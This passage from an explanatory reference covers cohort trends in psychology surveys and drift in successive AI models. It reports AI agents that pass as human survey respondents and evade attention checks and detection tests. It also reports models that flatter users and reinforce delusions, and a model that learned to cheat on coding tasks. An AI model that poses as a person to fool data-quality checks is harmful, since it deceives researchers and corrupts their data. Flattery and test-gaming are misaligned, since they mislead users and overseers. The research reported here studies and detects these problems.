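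They used data from the Long Beach Longitudinal Study to compare two cohorts of the same age tested 20 years apart. Among people with equal overall ability, the later cohort did better on the abstract questions, as the theory predicted. The tests were therefore not invariant, because invariance requires people with equal overall ability to do equally well on those questions in both cohorts. This failure of invariance is useful evidence about what changed, and an analysis that adjusted for it would have hidden it.

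This explanation isn't certain, because abstract sequences may also require people to hold more in mind at once, so better working memory could produce a similar pattern. Fox and Mitchum object that earlier studies defined memory demands in a way that already included abstraction. Researchers could separate memory from abstraction by testing people on long, concrete sequences and short, abstract ones. If the later cohort outperformed the earlier one only on the short, abstract sequences, memory would be an unlikely explanation.

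No one has made a comparable prediction for narcissism about which questions should change and why. Without one, whether to adjust the scores depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Raw scores are the right evidence for the claim that students describe themselves more boastfully than they used to, because that claim is about the answers themselves. But the warning that rising narcissism will make people treat each other badly is about a trait that affects behavior, so a rise in scores supports it only if the same score still goes with the same behavior.

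## How changing participant pools create or hide trends

A questionnaire that works the same way for every cohort can still show a false trend if the mix of participants changes. Suppose a college has two groups of students, one averaging 17 points and the other 14, with a standard deviation of 7. If the lower-scoring group grows from 20 to 50 percent of the sample, the overall average falls from 16.4 points to 15.5, or by 0.13 standard deviations, although neither group has changed.

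The same shift can hide a real change. If both groups' scores had risen by 0.9 points in the meantime, the overall average would have been 16.4 in both years, and a cross-temporal meta-analysis would have shown no trend.

With two groups, the composition effect is the gap between their averages multiplied by the change in one group's share, or 3 × 0.30 in the example. This calculation is a quick check on claims that a changed mix of participants explains a trend. *Egos Inflating Over Time* reported a rise in narcissism of about two points. If the groups differed by 3 points, the higher-scoring group's share would have to grow by 67 percentage points to produce that rise.

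When the groups' averages and shares both change, the total change has two parts:

change in overall average = sum of (mean share × change in group average) + sum of (mean group average × change in share)

Each mean is the average of the first-year and last-year values. Suppose the first group's average score rises from 17 to 18 points while its share of the sample falls from 80 to 50 percent, and the second group's average score rises from 14 to 16 while its share grows from 20 to 50 percent. The overall average rises from 16.4 to 17.0. The first sum, which measures change within the groups, is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 2, or 1.35 points. The second, which measures the effect of the changing mix, is 17.5 × (−0.3) + 15 × 0.3, or −0.75 points. The changing mix therefore hid more than half of the rise within the groups.

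### Wider access to college

American colleges had about 3.6 million students in 1959, of whom 36 percent were women, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. By 2010 they had about 21 million, and 57 percent were women. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds enrolled in college rose from about 26 percent in 1970 to 41 percent in 2010.

The growing share of women has only a small effect on most averages. If women and men differ by 0.25 standard deviations on some trait, an increase of 21 percentage points in the share of women moves the average by 0.05 standard deviations. That shift can still matter when the trend is small, as in the conformity experiments.

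Wider enrollment also changes which young people become students. Suppose a trait correlates at .3 with how likely someone is to enroll, and the students are always the people most likely to enroll. When enrollment grows from 26 to 41 percent, the students' average on the trait falls by about 0.09 standard deviations, even if the trait hasn't changed in the population (this reference's calculation, assuming normal distributions). That is too small to explain a change of a full standard deviation, but it could account for much of a weaker trend.

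Changes in enrollment can also mislead anyone who compares groups by education. Suppose five young people have vocabulary scores of 30, 28, 24, 20 and 16, and the first two go to college. Students average 29 and the others 20. If the person with 24 points also enrolls, students average 27.3 and the others 18. Both averages have fallen, although nobody's score has changed. The two-part formula would show a decline of 1.8 points within the groups, exactly offset by the larger share of students. Its first part measures a change in people only if each group contains the same kinds of people in both years.

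### From the campus laboratory to online panels

After 2010, psychologists began to recruit many of their participants through websites that pay people to complete short tasks. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Chandler and Shapiro counted fewer than 50 papers using MTurk data in the higher-impact social science journals in 2011, and more than 500 in 2015. According to Webb and Tangney's *Too Good to Be True* (2022), up to 45 percent of articles in top behavioral and social science journals in 2015 included at least one MTurk study.

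Research methods changed along with the participants. Sassenberg and Ditrich (2019), in *Research in Social Psychology Changed Between 2011 and 2016*, found that studies came to use larger samples, more online data collection and more self-report measures. They had expected this, because online questionnaires make large samples cheaper to collect.

A trend from laboratory studies in the 1990s to online studies in the 2010s compares students in front of an experimenter with paid adults at home. Researchers can measure the effect of this switch by giving both kinds of participants the same questionnaire in the same year.

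### Participants who have done the experiment before

Undergraduates might take part in several studies over a year or two, while MTurk workers take part in dozens on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Under the Hood of Mechanical Turk*. *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) showed that the same workers are likely to take part in several related experiments.

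In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) had people who had completed 12 experimental tasks for the Many Labs replication project repeat them a few days, a week or a month later. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially among people the researchers had switched to a different condition.

An effect could easily shrink if participants remember the other condition from an earlier session. In an anchoring experiment, for example, one group sees a low number before estimating the height of a mountain, and the other sees a high number. Someone who remembers last week's low number may pay less attention to the high one. Effects may shrink less in tasks whose purpose is harder to guess, such as many reaction-time tests.

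If experienced participants become more common, a stable effect will seem to fade. Suppose an effect is 0.50 standard deviations among newcomers and 0.35 among people who have done the task before. When the experienced share grows from zero to 60 percent, the average effect falls by almost a fifth, to 0.41. Subtracting the control group's average doesn't remove this error, because experience reduces the difference between the treatment and control groups.

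Asking people whether they have seen a task before only partly helps. Boyes (2016) quotes a warning from the 2015 paper that self-reports miss some repeat participants, including some whose behavior changed greatly. The paper recommends tracking participation directly or, if that isn't possible, using new materials or larger samples. A larger sample makes a weakened effect easier to detect but doesn't restore its original size, so it doesn't help measure a trend.

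### Careless and fraudulent respondents

The participant pool on a single platform can change quickly. In *An MTurk Crisis?*, Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) compared four waves of MTurk responses from before, during and after the summer of 2018 and found a substantial drop in data quality.

It is less clear whether bots or people were responsible. Webb and Tangney estimated that at best 2.6 percent of their MTurk sample was valid, and they blamed bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik objects that they analyzed raw data, included people who never finished the survey, and assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. He expects 5 to 10 percent of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

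Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, found that many of the suspected bots were people in India. His team showed pictures of objects to MTurk respondents who had given bad data before, and 96 percent used Indian English names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Video interviews confirmed that the respondents were human, and the team also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker accounts. Litman has a commercial interest in the subject because his company sells better-screened participants, but the pictures and interviews are fairly direct evidence.

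An influx of such respondents changes the sample's composition, but demographic questions can't reveal the change if the new respondents claim to be American. The influx can also create apparent trends in rare behaviors, because these respondents answered yes more often than no. If 5 percent of a sample says yes to everything, a behavior that nobody engages in will appear to have a prevalence of 5 percent.

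### AI systems that can pass as participants

Since 2025, researchers have also worried about survey answers generated by AI. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys without supervision. It sends each question to a language model, along with an invented persona and that persona's earlier answers. It then enters the reply with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

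The program passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also adjusted how much it appeared to know to fit its persona. It named 95.5 percent of U.S. state capitals correctly when its persona had a postgraduate degree, but 30 percent when its persona hadn't finished high school.

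On one personality questionnaire, the model's answers had an internal consistency of .99, much higher than the .82 typical of the NPI. On another, the model never agreed with two statements that expressed a wish for chaos. A researcher with the individual answers might notice these odd patterns, but a later meta-analyst who sees only published averages would not.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood conflated three things: people who get help from AI, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that maintain their own accounts on a recruitment platform without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is harder because platforms such as Prolific check identities and compare a person's behavior across many studies. The journal rejected the reply, and one of its authors works for Prolific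 while another used to advise it, but the distinction is a good one. Westwood acknowledges in his paper that nobody has precisely measured how common the problem is.

### How common AI-generated answers are

Estimates vary widely because researchers count different things. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flagged participants who pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for similar signs in a survey about drones and privacy. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people in person, then used the five that best separated the two groups. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* relied mainly on a detection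 tool made by Prolific, which funded the study.

| Study | Participants | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | 928, May–July 2025 | People whose text came from AI or another outside source | About 9% on Prolific |
| Xu and Malkin | 250, July–August 2025 | People with at least one AI-assisted written answer | Under 10% on Prolific, over 80% on MTurk |
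| Zhang and colleagues | 893 on seven platforms | People who failed any of five AI tests | 6% on Prolific, 41% on MTurk |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | 5,200 on ten platforms | Automated respondents | 11–16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere |

The first two studies mostly concern people who use a chatbot while answering. Xu and Malkin found no autonomous agents, and their count includes even people who used AI only to fix the grammar of one answer. This kind of help is not new. Zulkey (2024) reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT.

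Zhang and colleagues provide the most useful baseline, because 2.4 percent of the people they tested in person also failed at least one of the five tests. If the tests detect every AI agent, and human participants online behave like those tested in person, agents would make up a little under 4 percent of the Prolific sample and about 40 percent of the MTurk sample (this reference's calculation). These figures could be too high, because people who look up answers or paste text may also fail.

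They could also be too low if some agents escape detection. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests, and it passed every time. But it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Undetectable agents are therefore an unlikely source of income for now, though someone who wanted to distort a political poll might not mind the expense.

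The lower estimate comes from a tool that outsiders can't test, as Westwood points out in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In Prolific's own trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by humans. With so few humans, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.4 percent, so if the tool flags 1 percent of responses or less, all of them could be false positives. The flagged MTurk answers also showed poor comprehension, which suggests old-fashioned scripted bots, because chatbots outperformed humans on nearly all the study's quality measures.

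The evidence shows that an AI agent can complete a survey undetected, but it doesn't show that many agents do so outside MTurk. Human participants using AI assistance are more common. The study that reported few agents also found that differences in human data quality between types of platform mattered several times more than either agents or AI assistance.

### What AI answers could do to a trend

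Even a modest share of AI-written answers could distort a trend, because such answers were rare before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and affect only the most recent studies. In the keystroke study, the flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9 percent of a sample scores that much higher, the average rises by about 0.14 standard deviations, and people will seem to have become more capable. Undetected cheating can also reduce observed experimental effects by 10 percent, according to estimates in the same study.

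Zhang and colleagues show how much a bad platform can distort results. They asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 0.86 among people tested in person and 2.33 on MTurk. After they removed everyone who had failed an AI test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. A researcher who tested people in person one year and on MTurk the next would have seen a large change in opinion, but about three quarters of it would have come from participants who failed the AI test.

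AI can also change how people answer without writing anything for them. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, call this spillover. They cite evidence that spoken language has shifted since the release of ChatGPT, and suggest that participants may trust a partner in an online game less if they suspect it is a machine. Removing AI-written answers would leave these changes in the data. Whether that is a problem depends on the research question. A shift in how people speak is a real cultural change, but researchers can learn little about how people treat one another from participants who distrust a partner they think is a machine.

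Preventing AI use is difficult, too. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no signs of it in the answers. But usage on Prolific was already low, so finding none among 50 people is weak evidence that the request worked. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk reduced AI use but lowered data quality.

### Reweighting to a fixed population

The most common remedy for a changed mix of participants is to give some people more weight than others. In the invented college, a researcher would count each member of the first group 1.6 times and each member of the second 0.4 times. This would restore the original 80/20 mix in the later sample and return its average to 16.4 points. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, since 200 people weighted this way provide about as much information as 147 unweighted ones.

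Reweighting requires averages for each group, which many older papers don't report. It also can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded. For example, a researcher might reweight a 2005 sample to match the 1955 ratio of men to women, but the women who attended college in 1955 were probably wealthier than those who attended in 2005. Reweighting also can't restore a group that was common in the earlier studies but is absent from the later ones.

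The choice of population affects the overall trend whenever some groups changed more than others. In the example where the first group rose by one point and the second by two, the overall rise is 1.2 points with the original mix and 1.5 with the later one. Both figures are right, but they describe different populations, so a researcher should choose the population before looking at the results.

Reweighting does not protect against AI respondents, because they can claim any background. Westwood's program drew its personas' age, race, education and income from Census estimates. A sample of only these personas would match the American population on those characteristics and need almost no reweighting.

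### Comparing a site with itself

Following one campus over time avoids the main problem in the University of California dispute, but the campus may admit different kinds of students over the years, and students elsewhere may not have changed in the same way. A campus trend is more convincing if the researcher also checks admission rates, family income and fields of study for each year.

An online platform is a much less stable place to recruit participants than a campus. The quality of MTurk's data fell sharply between 2017 and 2018, and its regular workers gained experience with every study they completed. MTurk also announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so a psychologist without an account can no longer repeat an old MTurk study there.

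### Representative surveys of high-school seniors

A better solution is to draw a new representative sample of the same population every year, as Monitoring the Future does with American high-school seniors. Nearly all young Americans attend high school, so wider access to college doesn't affect the sample, and students don't volunteer through a psychology department.

Trzesniewski and Donnellan (2010), in *Rethinking "Generation Me"*, analyzed the answers of 477,380 high school seniors from 1976 to 2006. They found little evidence of meaningful change in egotism, individualism, self-esteem, hopelessness, happiness, loneliness, antisocial behavior, or time spent working or watching television. One exception was fear of social problems, which had declined.

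Twenge and Campbell replied in *Birth Cohort Differences in the Monitoring the Future Dataset and Elsewhere* (2010) that the same data were almost entirely consistent with earlier reports of generational change. They cited declines in trust and civic interest, and increases in materialism, expectations and self-satisfaction. They attributed the few discrepancies to measurement problems and to how Trzesniewski and Donnellan had labeled the variables.

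Part of this disagreement comes from Trzesniewski and Donnellan's correlation threshold of .10, which even the narcissism trend would not have reached. A significance test would be no better, since with 477,380 people a correlation of .003 between score and year would be statistically significant. Reporting every change in standard deviations would be more informative, and readers could then decide which ones matter.

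The rest is about what the questions measure. Agreeing that one is satisfied with oneself could be a sign of healthy self-esteem or of growing self-regard, depending on how researchers label it. A representative sample ensures that the right people answer, but it doesn't show what their answers mean or whether the questions have kept the same meaning since 1976.

Even representative surveys can show trends that come from changes in the population's makeup. If a group that scores 3 points lower than other seniors grows from 20 to 50 percent of all seniors, the average falls by 0.9 points even if neither group's scores change. The fall in the average is real, but only reweighting or separate results for each group would show its cause. The survey also misses young people who drop out before their final year. If more of them stayed in school in later decades, the average could change for the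 same reason that wider enrollment changes the average at colleges.

These surveys also can't provide data on traits they didn't measure at the time. Monitoring the Future doesn't include the NPI, so any estimate of how narcissism scores changed after 1982 still depends on which students volunteered.

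## Successive AI models as cohorts

AI researchers can often give a new test to a model from two years ago, whereas psychologists can't give a new questionnaire to students as they were in 1982. Developers release a model as a snapshot, a version whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change. Researchers can retest a snapshot alongside its successors as long as the developer still offers it or they have their own copy.

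The concepts of age, period and cohort apply fairly well to AI models. A model's release date corresponds to a person's year of birth, so models released at about the same time form a cohort. A model's age is the time since its release. The period is the date of the test together with the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, context management and scoring code that researchers use to test the model.

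A model's release date equals its test date minus its age, so age, period and cohort effects can't be fully separated by algebra alone, just as in people. But a snapshot should have no age effect, because nothing inside it changes. If the age effect is zero, two comparisons can separate the other two. Testing one snapshot at two dates gives the period effect, whereas retesting the same people twenty years later gives only the sum of the age and period effects. Testing two snapshots on the same day with the same harness gives the cohort effect.

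Researchers can also run an old harness on a new model. If they kept their prompts and code from 2024, they can use them in 2026 to test a model that didn't exist in 2024. Bell pointed out that doing this with people would require time travel.

One kind of age effect is still possible, because a model has little information about events after its training data ends. A test that keeps adding new material therefore gets harder for the same snapshot every year. *KoAGE* (2026), a test of recent Korean words, deals with this by scoring each model separately on words from before and after its training cutoff. It covers 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026 and gives them identical prompts. A fixed list of questions avoids the problem, since a snapshot unfamiliar with a word in 2025 will still be unfamiliar with it in 2027.

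### When the model isn't frozen

Some model names refer to different snapshots at different times. OpenAI's documentation says that "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in October 2025 in conversations with simulated users, many of whom were drifting into conspiracy theories or mania. The study counted negative behaviors, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and positive ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

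In August, the same 14 opening prompts had produced about ten times as many negative behaviors as positive ones. By October, positive behaviors were roughly ten times as common as negative ones. The older GPT-4o's scores barely changed between those dates, so a difference in the harness is unlikely to explain the reversal. OpenAI had probably started serving a different snapshot under the same model name, in which case the researchers were comparing two cohorts.

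Model names with a fixed date are safer, but researchers have reported changes in the models behind those too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes running the same experiment in May and June 2026 on the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. The model served as an evaluator, and its measured influence averaged 1.18 in May but was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation.

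That conclusion is too strong. A fault in the software that reads the model's answers could also produce eight exact zeros. The researchers argue that eight runs per month are plenty because the effect is so large, but all eight share whatever was unusual about that month's setup, so there are really only two observations for detecting an update. Testing a second dated snapshot in both months would have helped, because such a fault would probably have affected both models.

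There is also evidence of stability. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the same models' answers to identical prompts sent days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8 percent of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 85.6 percent of the time, but its average across questions barely changed because most of the changes cancelled out. But the paper also reports drift in a Claude model whose identifier Anthropic documents as fixed. The weights may well have stayed the same while something else in the service changed.

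Default settings are one candidate. Many services insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's question. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked nine models the same questions, changing only the stated date, which ranged across 2024. A model's scores on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 14 on math problems. They also tested a dated GPT-5.1 snapshot for a week. Its scores varied by up to 4 points between days, although two runs on the same day always gave the same score.

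These gaps are between the most extreme dates, so scores on two ordinary dates differ much less. One model's scores on its best and worst dates were 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation across dates was under 0.8 points. Scores showed no consistent trend over the year. The date therefore adds noise to each day's results, much as an economic crisis might shift every questionnaire study in the same autumn. Researchers who control the date in the prompt can keep it fixed, and others can spread their tests over several days.

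### Two models and two harnesses

Suppose an old model flattered the user in 30 percent of test conversations. Two years later, its successor does so in 45 percent, but the researchers have meanwhile rewritten their harness. They still have access to the old model, so they run it on the new harness and get 42 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 42% |
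| New model | not tested | 45% |

The apparent drift is 15 points, from a rate of 30 for the old model on the old harness to 45 for the new model on the new one. The old model's rate on the new harness was 42, so the harness accounts for 12 of those points and the difference between the models for 3. With human participants, researchers would have only the 30 and the 45, so they could not separate the two effects.

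The missing fourth test, the new model on the old harness, would show whether the harness affects both models equally. If it does, the new model should show the behavior in 33 percent of conversations on the old harness, and the models differ by 3 points on both harnesses. If the result is 45 percent, the harness makes no difference to the new model, and the models differ by 15 points on the old harness and 3 on the new one. If the result is 20 percent, the new model flatters users less often than its predecessor on the old harness and more often on the new one.

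This kind of dependence is called an interaction. If x is the result of the fourth test, then

interaction = (45 − 42) − (x − 30)

The interaction is zero when x is 33, −12 when x is 45, and 13 when x is 20. When the interaction is large, researchers should report a separate model difference for each harness, because averaging differences of 15 and 3 gives 9, which is not the difference on either harness.

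The fourth test needs a fair amount of data to be useful. With 1,000 independent conversations in each of the four conditions, the margin of error is about 4 points for the 3-point difference between the models and about 6 points for an interaction (this reference's calculation). Using the same questions in every condition usually makes both estimates more precise.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

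The best-known study of drift in AI models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), shows how much an interaction can matter. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions at once, so this was mainly a comparison of successive snapshots on the same harness. *ChatLog* (2023) instead recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every month, and some of them every day. That can show when a service changes, but not which snapshot produced each answer.

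Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that in the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly labeled 97.6 percent of 500 primes in March and 2.4 percent in June. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that neither version had been checking for factors and that only the default guess had changed.

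They also criticized the programming test, which counted an answer as correct only if the whole output ran as a program. The June version had begun to add formatting marks around its code, and these made the output fail even when the code itself was right.

Chen and colleagues addressed both objections in a revised version. They added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. This result is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism that the March version was guessing. Chen and colleagues drew the new numbers from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are even or end in 5. By this reference's calculation, a rule that calls a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only numbers without small factors, where that rule fails.

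Chen and colleagues also scored the code again after removing any other text. In another test, they asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", with and without an instruction to reason step by step. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.

| Test of GPT-4 | Harness | March | June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Output run as written | 52% | 10% | −42 |
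| Programming | Non-code text removed | 52% | 70% | +18 |
| Counting happy numbers | Told to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | −48.4 |
| Counting happy numbers | Not told to | 27.0% | 32.0% | +5.0 |

Both tests have all four cells, and in both the direction of the change depends on the harness. From the other three programming results, we would have predicted 70 percent for the June test with unmodified output, but the actual figure was 10 percent. The 18-point improvement is less certain because the test had only 50 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 19 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent.

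On the happy-number task, GPT-4's average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10 because the June version didn't follow the instruction to reason. This was a large change in behavior, and people who relied on that instruction lost something useful, but it wasn't evidence that the model could no longer count happy numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this distinction between capability, what a model can do, and behavior, what it does with a particular prompt. In a talk in October 2023, they listed sensitivity to prompts as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models.

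Some of the drift clearly exceeded random variation. GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while repeated runs disagreed on 2.8 percent of questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of the survey questions in March but 22.1 percent in June, because it had started to decline questions it labeled subjective.

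### What later studies did better

Later researchers have paid more attention to how large a difference could arise by chance. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations from each of four model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, under three prompts. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation where scores changed only by chance. Nearly half of the changes between generations were declines.

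Chance probably explains very little of that movement, but the harness may explain more. The researchers stopped every answer after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, even when the prompt asked for reasoning first. A newer model that reasons for longer could be cut off before answering. Qwen's truthfulness score, for example, rose from 42.5 to 51.3 percent and then fell to 24.7 percent in the third generation. Only one of the three prompts asked for reasoning, so the limit may not account for the whole fall. Rerunning the last two Qwen generations with a higher limit would show how much of the fall remains.

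Another improvement is to estimate the noise directly by repeating tests. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports 20 or 30 runs of gpt-4o-mini and a small Llama model under each condition. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports two runs of each chatbot per day. Answers differed more between consecutive days than within a day, but the researchers attribute most of the extra difference to the order of the questions, which changed daily. After 25 days, several models' ratings of presidential actions had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points, only somewhat less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which these models differed from other models on the same day.

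Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also checks that the test can detect a real change. He compared two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then trained models on medical advice with a known share of harmful examples. The test detected shifts of a few percentage points. With reasoning switched on, one model's answers barely changed until the training data was 90 percent harmful, but they shifted steadily with reasoning off. Comparing two models in only one of these settings could miss such a change.

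The closest recent match to the two-by-two design is an October 2025 comparison by Kirgis and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which lets programs query a model directly. Human graders scored each reply for negative behaviors, weighted by severity.

| | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 |

GPT-5 behaved much better in both places, but it improved by 10.8 points through the API and only 5.1 on the website. The difference is 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.2 (this reference's calculation from the published standard errors). Each model had only 14 conversations in each place, so it is fairly clear that the improvement was larger through the API, but not how much larger. The researchers also had to rely on OpenAI's word that the website and the API were using the same models.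 If they weren't, the difference between the website and API results is partly a difference between models.

Few studies rerun an old model in new software, the test that separated 12 points from 3 in the invented example. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compares texts by models from 2024 and 2026, and reruns one legacy model in a current version of the program LM Studio. If the rerun matches the 2024 texts, the researchers can be more confident that the other differences come from the models.

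### Where models differ from human cohorts

There are far fewer generations of models than studies of students. A cross-temporal meta-analysis may need about 25 studies, while Fan and colleagues had three generations per family. With three points, even a correlation of .99 isn't statistically significant, so a trend within one family usually describes only two changes. Combining families gives more data, but then the trend depends on which developers are included in which years. The narcissism dispute had the same kind of problem with which campuses were sampled in which years.

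Successive models also aren't independent. Kaplan notes that developers increasingly train models on filtered versions of the models' own outputs. A habit can therefore pass from one generation to the next, and two similar results in a row may have a single origin. Human generations learn from their predecessors too, but not from millions of selected samples of one predecessor's output. Researchers who treat each model as independent evidence will tend to overstate how certain a trend is.

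Developers change models on purpose. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it after a week. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's lower rate of such behavior reflects company policy. Such a trend may continue for years or reverse with the next release, so linear extrapolation is even riskier here than it is for anxiety or narcissism.

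A developer may also train a model against the behavior that a test measures, whereas nobody trains a generation of students to get a particular score on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. The model's improvement may not extend beyond similar tests. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and coauthors in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training made its behavior look good in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

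Even an accurate estimate of a cohort effect doesn't show what caused it. Two generations of a model can differ in size, training data and fine-tuning methods (fine-tuning is later training that shapes how a model responds). Fan and colleagues therefore claim only that scores from one release don't apply to the next. To find the cause, a developer would have to train two versions that differ in only one respect, which outsiders can rarely do with a large model.

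The last difference affects the statistics most. A thousand answers from one model are more like one student answering a thousand times than a thousand students answering once, so a single model has no spread among individuals from which to calculate a standardized change, d. Calculating d from the variation between repeated answers would make it depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random those answers are. Percentage points are a better unit for comparing models.

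Repeating a question gives a better estimate of how a model answers it, but doesn't show how the model would answer other questions. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits, expanded each question into six paraphrases, and treated the question as the unit of analysis. If answers to paraphrases of the same question correlate at 0.5, the 180 prompts for each trait contain about as much information as 51 independent prompts (180 / (1 + 5 × 0.5)). Writing more questions would therefore improve the estimate more than adding paraphrases.

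Composition effects can still occur when a service uses several models. Kirgis and colleagues note that ChatGPT may route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons before answering. If more conversations go to the better-behaved model, users will see a real improvement even though no model has changed.

### Which old models researchers can still test

Access depends mostly on whether the developer has published the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep the exact version and run it indefinitely. Fan and colleagues specify the version of each model they used. Even with the same version, new software or hardware can change results slightly, so researchers should record both when they retest a model.

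Researchers who study closed models depend on the developer to keep old versions available. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2023 that OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, which made research hard to reproduce. Some old models last longer. The researchers behind *KoAGE* reached GPT-3.5 Turbo through an API, though this doesn't mean that the snapshots from March and June 2023 still exist.

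In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that retiring models limits research comparing them with newer ones. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the promise for going further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but noted that the problem of practical access to old models remained unsolved.

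Preserving a model's weights is cheap compared with running the model for the public. Anthropic still retires old models because, it says, the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but made an exception by keeping it available. According to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model on the Claude website, and researchers can request API access. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every model.

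A developer that has preserved a model could retest it internally, or run an outside researcher's test harness and publish the results. Those results would be more convincing if the researcher had fixed the questions and scoring rules in advance, since outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

The old and new versions of a model are often available together for a few months, which is the best time to run both on both harnesses. If researchers also save every answer, they can apply new scoring rules after the old model disappears. Chen and colleagues published every answer they collected, so anyone can still rescore GPT-4's code from March 2023 without access to the model. Fan and colleagues kept only the totals, so they can't check which individual answers changed. Researchers would still need the old model to find out how it responds to a new prompt.

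## Whether a behavioral test stays comparable across AI models

Running an old model and its successor on the same harness removes differences in procedure, but the same question may still measure different things in the two models. One model might agree that it is talkative because it writes long replies, and another because it agrees with almost anything. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats measurement invariance as a requirement for comparing any two populations. The paper applies it to comparisons between models and people, but comparisons between model generations require it just as much.

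### Personality questionnaires written for people

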